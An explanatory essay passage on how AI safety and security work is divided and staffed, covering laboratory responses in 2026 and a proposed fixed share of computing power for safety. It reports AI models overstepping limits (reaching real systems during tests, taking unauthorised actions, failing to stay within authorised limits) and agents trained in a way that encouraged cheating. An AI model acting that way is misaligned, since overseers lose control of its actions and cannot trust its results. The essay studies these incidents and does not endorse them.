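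Cloud computing is the usual precedent for dividing responsibility between a supplier and its customers. The provider protects its data centres, while each customer decides who can open its files. If a customer makes its files public, the security of the data centre won't keep them private. Banking is a closer precedent. In 2011 American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the quantitative models they used, including models from outside vendors. They wanted each model to be challenged by informed people who hadn't built it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Once its postponed duties apply, organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to monitor them, keep their logs and assign competent people to oversee them.

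Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients by urgency. The developer tested it on records from many hospitals, but this hospital's patients are much older than average. Only the hospital can compare the model's rankings with what happened to its own patients. Its cybersecurity team is unlikely to notice if the model underestimates the urgency of chest pain in people over 80, because protecting a network requires different skills. The hospital would need to train its security staff to make these comparisons or hire people who can.

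Some supporters would base staffing on the number of people a system affects. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week might need one part-time owner with the authority to switch it off, while one that affects more than a million might need an owner, an independent reviewer and an internal auditor. This avoids burdening small organisations, but it doesn't account for how badly a system could hurt people. A system that sets drug doses for 200 patients may deserve more attention than one that recommends films to two million viewers.

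The main reply is that some work requires access to the most capable models and knowledge of how they were trained. When OpenAI's models mentioned goblins too often, customers could have noticed, but only OpenAI could trace the problem to a reward signal. A developer can also see attacks on many customers at once, at least when the model runs on the developer's servers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one hospital's precautions won't stop a criminal from using the model elsewhere.

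The supporters accept most of this. They want a modest number of specialists to work closely with the models and many more people to work in the organisations that use them. That division seems right for failures that depend on local circumstances, such as an overpowered token at PocketOS. It helps less when the cause is in training. Hugging Face's staff could lock OpenAI's agents out without access to the models, but they couldn't change the training that had encouraged the agents to cheat.

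The two sides also disagree about whether there are enough qualified people. Programmes that train AI safety researchers turn away most applicants, which supporters take as a sign that the field is short of paid posts rather than qualified people. But the rejected applicants may not be ready for the work. In the IAPP survey, 31 per cent of respondents said their organisation had too few qualified AI professionals and 32 per cent mentioned budget constraints, so the survey doesn't support one explanation over the other. Many more, 49 per cent, mentioned a poor understanding of AI and its underlying technology.

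### What the laboratories paid for in 2026

AI laboratories have more money than most of the organisations in these surveys, and they can change how they train their models. Their decisions in 2026 therefore give a better idea of what companies buy when they take both security and misalignment seriously.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public statement of its safety goals, separates security from alignment. It defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and alignment as ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own. Safeguards, a third category, prevent people from using the models dangerously. Keeping a model inside its test environment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, since it protects the outside world from the model without changing what the model tries to do.

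Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after two sets of incidents. The company had reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, because an outside partner's test environment had accidentally given them internet access. Britain's institute had then reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The usual cyber safeguards were off in both sets of tests.

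Better isolation would have prevented the three cases in the partner's environment, but it wouldn't have helped with the British test, because the testers wanted the model to have internet access. They needed a model that behaved acceptably with that access, or monitoring that stopped the model in time.

Anthropic's most concrete changes were about isolation. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use environments with no internet access by default, confirm the isolation before every test, and watch the model throughout. Anthropic also blocked outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people with permanent access to model weights and customer data. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent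 cyber incidents* adds that the company planned changes to the models and an independent review with METR.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to other work. ITPro says they were seconded mainly to security. eSecurity Planet says Anthropic had temporarily moved them to security, reliability and privacy during an earlier company-wide effort, in which case the move wasn't a response to the summer's incidents. In both accounts, the move mostly supported the kind of protection that a bank's security department also provides.

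Anthropic's reasons for delaying training expanded from security to include alignment. In October, the company told potential investors that it had held up the early training of a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that early training of the next model would begin in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment as well as security, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

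Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others. The announcement, as Mathur describes it, doesn't break these numbers down by subject. Some of the work is plainly cybersecurity, including restricted computing clusters and software to replace products from outside suppliers. But the company was also improving its training data and the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Before adopting major new training methods, it planned to assess whether they would make models harder to monitor.

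OpenAI relied more on stopping work. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and a wider pause followed in September. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in those tests.

| Response | Does it limit what a model or an intruder can reach? | Does it change how a model behaves? |
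|---|---|---|
| Tests without internet access (Anthropic) | Yes | No |
| Restricted clusters and less access to weights (Anthropic) | Yes | No |
| Moving about 150 engineers (Anthropic) | Mostly | Not directly |
| Better training data and reinforcement learning tasks (Anthropic) | No | That is the aim |
| Training pauses (OpenAI) | While they last | Only if developers use the time to change the training |
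| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, by keeping it from the public | No |

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra matters because a test of behaviour appears to have delayed a commercial product, although shelving the model doesn't repair it. An ordinary security review could have passed the model if its servers were well protected.

Companies may find spending on security easier to justify than spending on AI safety partly because they can count the security problems they fix. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure doesn't show how many were serious, but no laboratory could give even a rough equivalent for misaligned tendencies. Ordinary organisations have the same difficulty. In the IAPP survey, 61 per cent of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance.

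A laboratory's losses from delays also go beyond its staff's salaries. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay.

### A fixed share of computing power

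In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power should always go to safety research, monitoring and measures that reduce harm, whether or not there has been a new law or an incident. He doesn't suggest a percentage.

His rule is an alternative to working on safety and products one after the other. Some people hope to build an AI system that is good at research, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI widely. Barak doubts there will be a convenient time to do this, because he expects companies to build AI into high-stakes work gradually, well before any system becomes a superhuman safety researcher. Under a fixed share, safety work would grow with the company's total computing power.

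The same passage of his essay compares AI safety to computer security, but the rule would make sense without the comparison because it doesn't require an attacker, a flaw that developers can patch, or an identifiable victim. It also avoids a weakness of budgets that grow only after something goes wrong. Under such budgets, an industry facing a rare but huge loss could spend nothing on prevention for years.

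In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same year.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power could have shrunk, because the promise covered a share of what the company had at the time rather than a permanent share. A company that has 100 units of computing power, sets aside 20 for safety and then doubles its total every year will have 800 units after three years. The original 20 will be only 2.5 per cent of that total, while a permanent 20 per cent share would be 160 units.

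Counting research and monitoring towards the same safety share could also leave too little computing power for research. Suppose a company uses 40 per cent of its computing power to answer customers, and monitoring each answer takes a quarter as much computing as producing it. Monitoring then uses 10 per cent of the total. If the safety share is also 10 per cent, nothing remains for research on why models misbehave. Barak thinks safety may eventually require more computing power for monitoring answers than for producing them, which for this company would mean more than 40 per cent of the total.

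A company could also meet the rule's fixed share and still leave a token with excessive permissions in a file, because narrowing permissions and improving test environments require engineers far more than computing power. Nor does a fixed share guarantee results, since a laboratory could spend the money on research that doesn't work.

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more closely may make it safer, but customers want that too, so the company would have paid for much of the training anyway. An auditor could check computing records fairly easily once somebody had decided which jobs to count. Separate minimums for research and monitoring would stop one from crowding out the other, but companies could then argue about which work belongs in each category.
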